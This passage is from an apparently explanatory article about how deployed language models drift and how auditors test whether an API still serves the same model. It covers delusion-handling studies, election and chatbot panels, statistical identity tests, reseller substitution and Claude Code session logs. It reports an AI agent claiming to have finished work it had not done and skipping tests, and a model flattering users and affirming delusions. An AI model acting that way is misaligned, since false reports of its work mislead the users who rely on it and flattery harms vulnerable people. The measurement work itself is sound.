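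The Wikipedia task, the only one that used an agent, shows how formatting can also produce an apparent improvement. The harness came from LangChain, an open-source toolkit, and required the model to write each action in a fixed format. In one example, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in a form the harness couldn't parse, which caused an error. GPT-4's rise from 1.2 to 37.8 percent therefore reflects, at least in part, a better fit with this harness. GPT-3.5's score on the same task fell by almost 9 points. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a new model version can stop working with one harness and start working with another.

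### One API name, two months apart

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a later study, came closer to users' usual question of whether the model behind a name has changed. It tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. The researchers started from 14 opening messages, such as one from a user who has slept for two hours and sees signs in the elevators. Another model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders marked each of ChatGPT's replies for good behavior, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

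Kirgis and colleagues compared their tests from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted, limited to the same 14 openings. GPT-5, under the API name gpt-5-chat-latest, went from showing roughly ten times as much bad behavior as good in August to about ten times as much good as bad in October. A dated snapshot of GPT-5 was the judge for this comparison.

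GPT-4o, also called through the API, scored about the same in both months, which makes the GPT-5 result more convincing. GPT-4o's scores serve as a comparison series, a parallel set of measurements that the event under study should not affect. If the judge had become more lenient, or the simulated user less easily led, GPT-4o's scores should have improved too. The evidence is still thin, with 14 conversations per model at each date. Two dates also can't show when GPT-5 changed, or whether it changed more than once.

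Kirgis and colleagues write that the behavior changed "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same". The model name stayed the same, but it was an alias that, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in their appendix, points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT. An obvious possible cause, which they don't mention, is an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI announced on 3 October 2025 to make it recognize and support people in distress.

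OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default model of 15 August with the one OpenAI launched on 3 October. The share of replies that met OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent on a test with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7 to 97.6 percent on a test of unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI built both tests around cases that its models had been handling badly, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversations. None of the other 11 categories of disallowed content changed by more than 13 points, and accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46 to 44 percent. The largest changes were in the area that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and in the same direction as the changes they found.

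The update is probably the cause, but the available dates don't confirm it. OpenAI began the rollout to ChatGPT users on 3 October, and its announcement doesn't say when the API alias moved. Kirgis and colleagues date their tests only to early October. If the update was responsible, it wasn't silent either, since OpenAI announced it the day the rollout began. Still, someone who saw only the API name and two sets of scores couldn't have told whether the model had been updated.

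### Chat interface and API

Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the October test in ChatGPT's chat interface, where research assistants copied in each message by hand. This matters because almost everyone who studies drift uses an API, while most people use a chat product. The table gives the human graders' average scores per reply, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Model | Bad behavior, API | Bad behavior, chat | Good behavior, API | Good behavior, chat |
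|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 (1.48) | 7.40 (1.33) | 0.29 (0.07) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 (0.65) | 2.26 (0.42) | 5.05 (0.80) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the chat interface. Its bad behavior was 5.3 points higher through the API (standard error about 2.0), and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat interface. GPT-5 seemed to behave slightly better through the API, with good behavior 1.8 points higher (standard error about 1.0), but that could be chance. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than these standard errors suggest because both settings used the same opening messages.

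A chat product can add its own system prompt, tools, safety filters and routing between models, so it can be expected to behave somewhat differently from the API. Drift measured through an API may therefore not describe what people see in the product. The product can change while the API stays the same, or the reverse. One name can also refer to two versions on the same day. OpenAI reported in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT was now an August version, while its coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version. A test record should therefore include the product as well as the model's name and the date.

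### Near-daily questions before the 2024 election

Researchers who test a model on many dates can see when its behavior changed and whether the change lasted. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They reached that number by writing 573 questions and asking each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. They spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

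They divided the questions by whether the news should affect the answers. Answers to what they call endogenous questions, such as the date of the election, should stay the same all season. Answers to exogenous questions, such as which candidate voters trust on the economy, may reasonably change. A third group of 32 baseline questions, unrelated to the election, came from mathematics, medical and general-knowledge tests. Eight of the models had no internet access, so the news could not have caused a lasting change in their answers, even to exogenous questions.

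The answers were free text, so Cen and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. For each question they then calculated how far a day's answer lay from the average answer over the whole period:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here **u** is the embedding of that day's answer and **v** is the average embedding. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens. The researchers averaged these distances over all questions in a category and plotted the averages by date.

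This measure can pick up small changes in wording across hundreds of answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. It would also miss a model switching from one answer to another exactly halfway through the study, because both answers would be about equally far from the average and the plot would show no step. Comparing each day with the first few weeks instead would avoid this problem.

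Cen and colleagues found three clear step changes. They could explain the one on 2 October, which appeared only in GPT-4o. They had called that model by an alias, which OpenAI moved from the May snapshot to the August snapshot between 2 and 3 October. This is a useful check on the method because the change appeared on the right date and in the right model.

The researchers could not explain the step changes on 3 and 24 September, which were mild. Before 3 September, a typical answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a question about vote shares said it was not possible to predict specific percentages. Afterwards, a typical answer began with an apology and said the model could not predict the result with any certainty. On 24 September, one of the model's answers changed from describing Kamala Harris's predicted rating as "net unfavorable" to mentioning the challenges she faced in public perception.

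Cen and colleagues suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to events in the campaign. There is reason to doubt this for 3 September, when several Claude and GPT models changed, because two rival companies are unlikely to have made similar adjustments on the same day. The researchers had also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a fixed snapshot. A change in their own software, which sent the questions to all the models, would explain the coincidence more easily. Their queries to Perplexity, another provider in the study, switched to a different model name that day, so they were editing at least part of the software around then. However, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no step, which this explanation would have to account for.

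At least one other apparent change did come from the measurement. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off every answer after 128 tokens. Results for GPT-4o with web search changed abruptly around 11 and 12 October, and when the researchers looked at the answers, they found that more were being cut off before reaching the point. The model may have started writing longer introductions, but the cutoff made the change look much larger.

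Between the steps, the answers fluctuated irregularly, most of all in Gemini 1.0 Pro and least in Claude 3 Haiku. This puzzled Cen and colleagues, who had set the temperature to 0 for models without web access and believed this ruled out randomness. Batching and rounding, described earlier, could explain at least some of the fluctuation. Running each question several times on the same day would have shown how much. Asking the baseline questions daily would also have helped, since they give the cleanest test for changes unrelated to elections, but the budget allowed them only once a week.

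### Thirty days of chatbot judgments

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, all used through their ordinary chat interfaces. In each run, they scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and gave their confidence and a short comment on each. The second run immediately followed the first, each in a fresh temporary chat, for a total of 16,500 judgments.

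The two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude models and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev thinks this increase is more likely due to the order of the items than to drift. He shuffled the list every day but used the same order for both of that day's runs, so item order added noise to comparisons between days but not to same-day comparisons. Shuffling the list separately for each run would have solved this. As the gap between runs increased from one day to 25, the differences grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

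Against this background, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services.

| Service | Days affected | Change in the answers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18–21, 23 and 24 September | Comments grew from 71.0 to 82.5 characters; average score for reforms fell from 3.67 to 3.41 | The model reported a different knowledge cutoff |
| Mistral | From 27 September | Comments on actions grew from 30.8 to 89.5 characters; confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 | The interface changed, and the provider had announced a migration |
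| Claude Opus 5 | 15, 16, 18, 19 and 21 September | Share of zero scores for actions rose to 8.0 and 14.3 percent at the two effort settings, from 2.5 percent or less | None in what the model reported about itself |

The Mistral change is the clearest. An option in the interface was renamed on 27 September, and the separate Think mode disappeared the next day. According to its release notes, Mistral was moving accounts to a new product in phases. On five of Vasilyev's eight measures, the daily values after the switch were either all higher or all lower than every value before it. The new system's answers were also more consistent with each other and closer to those of the other chatbots. Mistral's confidence dropped once and stayed at the lower level, but a straight line fitted through the month would have shown a gradual decline. The migration changed several things at once, and Mistral's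 documentation doesn't state which model the new system uses, although it named the model family behind the old Think mode. Vasilyev therefore can't separate the effect of a new model from that of a new harness.

For Sonnet 5, the first clue came from a question outside the main test. Vasilyev asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff, the date up to which their training data runs. Sonnet 5 normally answered January 2026, but on six days it answered August 2026, and on 28 September it gave both answers. Models are unreliable about their own cutoffs, so these answers alone would prove little. Vasilyev then compared the model's judgments on the six days it answered August with those on the 23 days it answered January, leaving out 28 September. He used a permutation test, which tries every possible way of choosing six of the 29 days and counts how often the difference is at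 least as large as the real one. For comment length, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the possible choices produced such a difference.

A permutation test treats the days as interchangeable, but neighboring days often resemble each other, and each of the six August days was next to another August day. A temporary, unrelated drift could therefore also have produced a small p-value. Such a drift is a harder explanation to sustain for 22 September, the day in the middle, when Sonnet 5 again reported January and both its comment length and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to their usual levels. The next day, the reported cutoff and both measures shifted again. A slow drift would not make the cutoff and the two measures change back and forth together.

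Vasilyev concludes that Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name on those days. It wasn't the released Sonnet 5.5, which reported a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September. The two answers on that day would fit a service that splits requests between two versions, but a chat user can't check this.

The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker because Vasilyev picked out the unusual days by looking at the scores. The five most neutral days in any month will look more neutral than the rest, even if nothing has changed. Vasilyev acknowledges this and gives no p-values for the comparison between the unusual days and the others. Instead, he compares all nine days before 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, with all 21 days from then on. Eleven of 12 measures differ at the 5 percent level, even though four of the first nine days were ordinary.

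The release date didn't depend on the scores, but the decision to split the month there may have depended on them. A seven-day episode could have started on any of 24 days in the month, so it had a 1 in 24 chance of ending the day before any particular date. Vasilyev also saw Sonnet 5.5 appear that month, and the chance of an episode ending just before one of two releases by coincidence is about 1 in 12. A link with the release is therefore only plausible.

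There is better evidence that the episode happened at all. Vasilyev ran the two effort settings in separate chats, and their average scores, ignoring sign, had a correlation of 0.93 over the month. Random variation within each chat wouldn't make them move together like that, so the cause must have affected both settings. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since 24 July, and the model's stated knowledge cutoff stayed the same throughout. Sonnet 5's episode overlapped with this one on only three days and continued after it had ended, so a single switch for all Claude models would not explain both.

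### Two dates or every day

Comparing two dates can mislead when changes are temporary. Suppose someone had tested Opus 5 at its highest effort setting on 13 September and again on 12 October. Both were ordinary days, so the tester would have concluded that nothing had changed. If the first test had been on 15 September instead, the tester would have found far fewer zero scores in October and might have reported a lasting improvement.

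Providers' records include other temporary changes. OpenAI accidentally lowered the Extended thinking setting of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT on 10 January 2026 and restored it on 4 February. Tests run only on 9 January and 5 February would have missed the change. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it.

Testing on only two dates does allow more thorough tests. Chen and colleagues could give each version 1,000 numbers, try a second prompt, clean up the code and read the reasoning. Both snapshots were also still available, so they could go back to them when critics raised objections. Nobody can go back to Sonnet 5 as it was on 19 September to ask questions that Vasilyev didn't.

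Measuring five configurations daily for thirty days on a dozen measures gives a tester many chances to find a pattern that is only noise. A tester can guard against this by deciding in advance which measures matter and how large a change counts, or by using one signal to pick the days and a different one to test them, as Vasilyev did with Sonnet 5's knowledge cutoff.

Daily tests of an agent also have little power to detect short episodes. Suppose the developer runs ten fixed tasks a day and her agent normally skips the project's tests on 18 percent of them. A six-day episode gives her 60 runs. Even if she knew which six days to look at, the rate would have to rise to about 33 percent for her to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Vasilyev could detect smaller changes because each configuration returned 110 scored judgments a day. The developer can partly make up for having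 fewer runs by also recording numerical measures for every run, such as the length of the final message or the number of commands the agent ran. These often change more visibly than success rates, as with GPT-4's 4-character answers, but a change in length is only a reason to look closer.

Neither design identifies a cause. In the two panels, the only changes with a good explanation were those for which a provider had published something, such as OpenAI's dated snapshots for GPT-4o or Mistral's release notes. For the rest, the series showed when the change happened and which models it affected, which helps rule out causes. If several companies' models change abruptly on the same day, the researcher's software is a more likely cause than if only one model does. When the developer sees an abrupt change she can't explain, she should run her larger set of tasks immediately, because the version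 that caused it may be gone within a week.

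## Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A daily series like Vasilyev's can show that a chatbot's answers changed on a certain day, but not whether the provider was serving a different model. An identity test checks whether two samples of output, one from a reference and one from the API today, could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities. It does not score either sample for quality.

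Many of a model's answers can change while its accuracy changes much less, as GPT-4's medical exam results showed. An identity test would count every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another, which don't affect accuracy.

A test can only show whether an API matches the reference it is compared with. If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a copy and compare the API with it. For a commercial model such as Claude, the only reference is usually the API's own earlier output. An auditor who saved output in June could later show that the service had changed, but not that it was serving the advertised model in June.

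### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text an API returns. The auditor sends both systems the same prompts several times at temperature 1, then measures how similar the answers to each prompt are. The measure, called a Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

*k*(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* where *y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ

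The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For one prompt it is

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference, *q* and *q*′ are two from the API, and E is the average over all such pairs. The auditor then averages over prompts. If the systems are the same, two answers from different systems will be as similar, on average, as two answers from one system, and the terms cancel.

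Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 80 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match 68 percent of the time, two API answers match 50 percent of the time, and a reference answer matches an API answer 50 percent of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

With only a few answers, the estimate won't be exactly zero even if nothing has changed. The auditor can use a permutation test, which Vasilyev applied to days, to find how large the estimate gets by chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two systems and recomputes the estimate each time.

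Gao and colleagues first tried this on open models that they had watermarked or quantized to several levels. Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save money. They used 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. The test's median power was 77.4 percent, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit precision.

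The test also detected light fine-tuning. It flagged Llama 3 8B more than half the time after the model was trained for one pass on 1,000 examples. It did so even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia passages, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what a provider changed.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 live endpoints (an endpoint is a model as served by a particular company) matched Meta's weights. The endpoints covered four Llama models served by nine companies, and an endpoint passed if it matched the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed, including all four at Perplexity, whose version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and says the company didn't see the results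 before publication. Each set of prompts cost less than a dollar to run, even on the most expensive endpoint.

### Tracking log probabilities

Text is an inefficient way to learn a model's probabilities, because each token is only one draw from them. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The test records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates and disregards the returned token.

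These numbers fluctuate between identical requests because of the batching and rounding effects described earlier, so one reading is not enough. The test averages 10 readings from each period and calculates

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

where *ā*ᵢ and *b̄*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test again shows whether *S* is larger than chance would produce.

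To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model, ranging from almost untouched to badly damaged. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. Others are fine-tuned with LoRA (a method that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices), have some of their weights removed, or have random noise added. They applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

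Each detection method's score is its AUC, the probability that comparing an altered copy with the original gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, accuracy on 100 algebra questions 0.878, and the text test 0.670. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the text test did so only when half the weights were removed. LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect, probably because it changes the weights so little. In one model, a single LoRA step changed them about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

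Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live endpoints at 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is consistent with Ted Sanders's statement that OpenAI doesn't silently change models in its API. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and, to avoid false alarms, reported a change only if *S* rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A small change, or one that a provider phased in over several weeks, could therefore have gone unnoticed.

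The researchers also couldn't confirm the changes they found. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

The main obstacle to using this method is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23 percent of the responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. Chauvin and colleagues name models from xAI, OpenAI and makers of open-weight models, but none from Anthropic, so the developer, who uses Claude, would probably need a test based on text.

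### Why some prompts are far more sensitive than others

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, a later paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), presents a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The method uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

The case of two tokens shows why a tie matters. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If the first token's score is higher by *δ* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of the first token is

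*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*δ*/*T*))

When the scores are tied, *δ* is 0 and each token appears half the time. If an update raises the first token's score by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of requests. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995 percent, so the second token almost never appears.

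Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect on an ordinary prompt. If the first token leads by a wide margin, it appears almost every time both before and after the update. The information one request gives about a small change in *δ* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². As *T* approaches zero, this quantity grows without limit for a tie and shrinks to zero for any other prompt. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of tokens and almost any small change in the weights.

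Exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never happen in theory, but limited numerical precision makes them fairly common in practice. Even at temperature 0, rounding differences between requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. To find border inputs, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs.

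A later check sends each of the five prompts three times. For each prompt, it compares the new answers with the reference answers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their frequencies. If the reference answers are split evenly between two tokens and all three new answers are the same one of those two, the distance is 0.5. An unchanged model would produce this result a quarter of the time for one prompt, but for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

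On an extended version of TinyChange, this method scored an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's price for GPT-4.1. The best text-only alternative, the MMD test at temperature 0, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

The researchers checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who missed the changelog entry would have kept using the old name without knowing about the switch.

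The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 fairly cheap endpoints and found border inputs on 78 percent of them. On two others, the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. Some models also don't let users set the temperature. The table compares the three methods and gives the cost of each check at GPT-4.1's price.

| | Text samples | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
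|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | MMD, from matching tokens | Average difference in log probabilities | Total variation distance between first tokens |
| Access needed | Text at temperature 1 | Log probabilities of the top tokens | Text at the lowest temperature |
| Requests per check | 250 from each system | 10 in each period | 15, after a one-time search |
| Cost per check | About 33 cents | About 0.03 cents | About 0.03 cents |
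| Smallest fine-tuning change detected | 42 steps, more than half the time | 1 step | 1 step |
| Live endpoints flagged | 11 of 31 | 29 of 189 | 8 of 53 |

The first two costs include collecting the reference sample. The shares of endpoints flagged aren't comparable, because the text test compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights at a single point in time, while the other two methods tested for changes over time.

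### Possible causes of an alarm

An alarm from any of these tests could mean that the provider retrained the model, lowered its precision, added a hidden system prompt or moved it to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues treat all of these as changes, since each can make research harder to reproduce. One of the changes their log-probability tracker flagged, at the provider Chutes, was probably cosmetic. The decoded tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, which suggests a change to the software that converts tokens into text.

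The outputs sometimes contain clues about the cause of a difference. In the 2024 audit, Perplexity's answers to one prompt were unusually alike, and three samples all cited the same publisher and year. A lower temperature than the auditors had requested could produce this without any change to the weights. An auditor can test such a guess on an open model by running a local copy with the suspected setting and checking whether the difference disappears, but the developer can't do this with Claude because its weights aren't public.

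The size of the statistic is also a poor guide to whether users will notice a change. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming problems across pairs of Llama endpoints and versions. MMD explained only about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap between the paired systems. In some pairs, both systems failed almost every problem, but one wrote incorrect code and the other produced nonsense, so their outputs differed greatly while their accuracy was about the same.

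A test can also miss a change that matters. A provider could make answers shorter by making the model more likely to stop, which might not affect the first token. A new safety filter might act only on certain requests. The developer's agent also sends a long system prompt and tool descriptions that a bare test prompt leaves out, so a new version of her harness could change the agent's behavior while every API test passed.

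The quick tests are therefore best used to decide when to run slower ones. If a quick test raises an alarm, the developer can run her fixed set of coding tasks, which measures the behavior she cares about. She should also account for false alarms, which add up with repeated testing. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a weekly check would raise two or three a year even if nothing changed, and a daily check about 18.

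A provider might also use the wrong model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could mix in answers from a cheaper model at random, or recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. Partial substitution is hard to distinguish from the effects of providers' legitimate choices of temperature, repetition penalty and default system prompt.

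*API-TAIL* (2026) shows how much this variation can weaken a test. It set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate a range of legitimate settings, then simulated a provider that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with a different model. Neither the MMD test nor the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever raised an alarm.

*API-TAIL* treats changes to the whole batch separately from odd individual answers. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each answer is under it. The auditor then makes a single temperature adjustment, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings, and counts the answers that still stand out. In 13 of 16 tests, the method detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time. When an older Qwen model answered a quarter of the requests, the method detected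 it 73 to 98 percent of the time in three tests but only 7 percent of the time in a fourth, where the substitute's answers came from its maker's own platform at default settings. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT.

### Substitution by resellers

The risk of getting a different model is greatest when users buy access from a reseller instead of the model's developer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to commercial models without documenting where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. From September to December 2025, they tested three popular ones, each on eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

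Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a set of carefully chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. This method, called fingerprinting, should still recognize a model after a minor update, whereas the earlier tests should detect any change. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were unusually far from those of the official API.

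| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason before answering |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |

The matches for the two GPT-5 endpoints are uncertain. On a set of competition mathematics problems, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, which is implausibly high for a model with nine billion parameters. LLMmap picks the nearest of the 60 models in its database, so it returns one of them even if the real model isn't there. The evidence that these endpoints didn't behave like GPT-5 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were GLM-4. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identification but doesn't prove it.

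On six endpoints set up to measure error rates, half of which secretly served the wrong model, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7 percent and missed 18.7 percent. The MMD test's result on a live endpoint could also depend on the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers when the prompts were mathematics problems and failed at all three when they were harmful requests.

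The right model can also behave very differently through a reseller than through the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, checking only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

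*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, distinguishes between a model's family, its exact version, the endpoint that serves it and the routing of each request. Evidence about one doesn't establish the others. For example, a fingerprint might show that the developer's agent was using some Claude model without showing whether it was Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, or whether every request went to the same one.

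### A drift claim that depended on a reseller

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) attributed to OpenAI a change that may have come from a reseller. The study tested whether a judge model's preferences can shape an agent that learns from its judgments. The agent chose among 11 strategies, such as solving a problem step by step or using analogies. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from a fixed strategy. The agent then used winning strategies more often and losing ones less.

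Liu measured whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The coupling coefficient is

*γ* = ‖**w**(A→B) − **w**(B)‖ / ‖**w**(B)‖

where **w**(B) is the mix of strategies the agent learns from task type B alone, and **w**(A→B) is the mix it learns from B after training on A. A value near zero means that the earlier training made no difference.

In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.176 for the switch from text tasks to tasks about describing or designing images. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got 0.000 in all eight runs. The paper calls a silent model update "the only plausible explanation", but both batches went through a proxy service, api2d, which could also have changed something.

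On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment again with the same snapshot name through another service, DMXAPI. The effect returned, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 under two learning rules and no zeros in ten runs. The paper describes a DMXAPI run as a completed official API replication, but its limitations section says no official replication was attempted. The paper still attributes the June result to a GPT-4o update.

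A lasting change to the snapshot would not explain why the effect returned. OpenAI could have changed the model and then changed it back, but a fault at api2d or in Liu's software is at least as plausible. A result of exactly zero in every run is suspicious because the agent picks its strategies at random, so two rounds of training should almost never end with identical mixes if the judge's verdicts have any effect. If the proxy had returned errors or empty replies that the software skipped, the mixes would have stayed at their starting values and *γ* would have been zero every time. Liu doesn't report checking for this, though the paper excludes another GPT-4o result, with exactly equal strategy weights and zero accuracy, as a data artifact.

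The later runs don't prove that DMXAPI was serving GPT-4o, either. GPT-4o mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus gave coefficients of 1.145 and 1.059 in the same study, so a value around 1 is no evidence of which model was the judge. Chauvin and colleagues tracked this snapshot on OpenAI's endpoint from June to December 2025 and detected no change, but that was half a year before Liu's experiment.

Liu could have narrowed this down with an identity test in June, sending the same 25 prompts to api2d and directly to OpenAI on the same day. A clear difference between the two sets of answers would have pointed to the proxy. If the two sets had matched but differed from answers saved in May, a change at OpenAI would have been more likely, provided api2d had also been passing requests to OpenAI in May.

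## Incident reports and session logs

In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings, and said that its API had worked normally throughout. If so, an identity test of the API would have detected no change. The evidence came from logs on one user's computer and from Anthropic's account of its changes. The dates in these two sources don't match well.

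### Who wrote the log analysis

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public bug report on Claude Code's GitHub page. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude had performed better in January but now ignored instructions and claimed to have finished work it hadn't.

Her issue included a long statistical report. The analysis was almost certainly Ben Vanik's work, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* both credit the report to her. Vanik published the report under the username benvanik as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from Vanik's data. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a user called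 noxa claimed to have written the report in the issue and linked to a script on Vanik's GitHub account.

The report's authorship affects how reliable its evidence is. The logs came from one person, who already believed that Claude was getting worse and who also typed the prompts and interrupts that the report counts. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, drafted the report. Readers can check many of the counts against each other, but the explanations of why they changed are mostly conjecture.

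### What changed in the logs

Claude Code saves the user's prompts, the model's replies and every tool call from each session in a file. Vanik had 6,852 of these files from 30 January to 1 April, containing 234,760 tool calls. They covered four projects, three of them parts of a compiler called IREE. The report labels the first two weeks "good" and the weeks from 8 March "degraded".

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar | 24 Mar–1 Apr |
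|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| User interrupts per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Visible self-corrections ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

An interrupt means the user pressed Escape to stop the agent. None of these measures needs a judge model, so a change of judge can't explain the trend.

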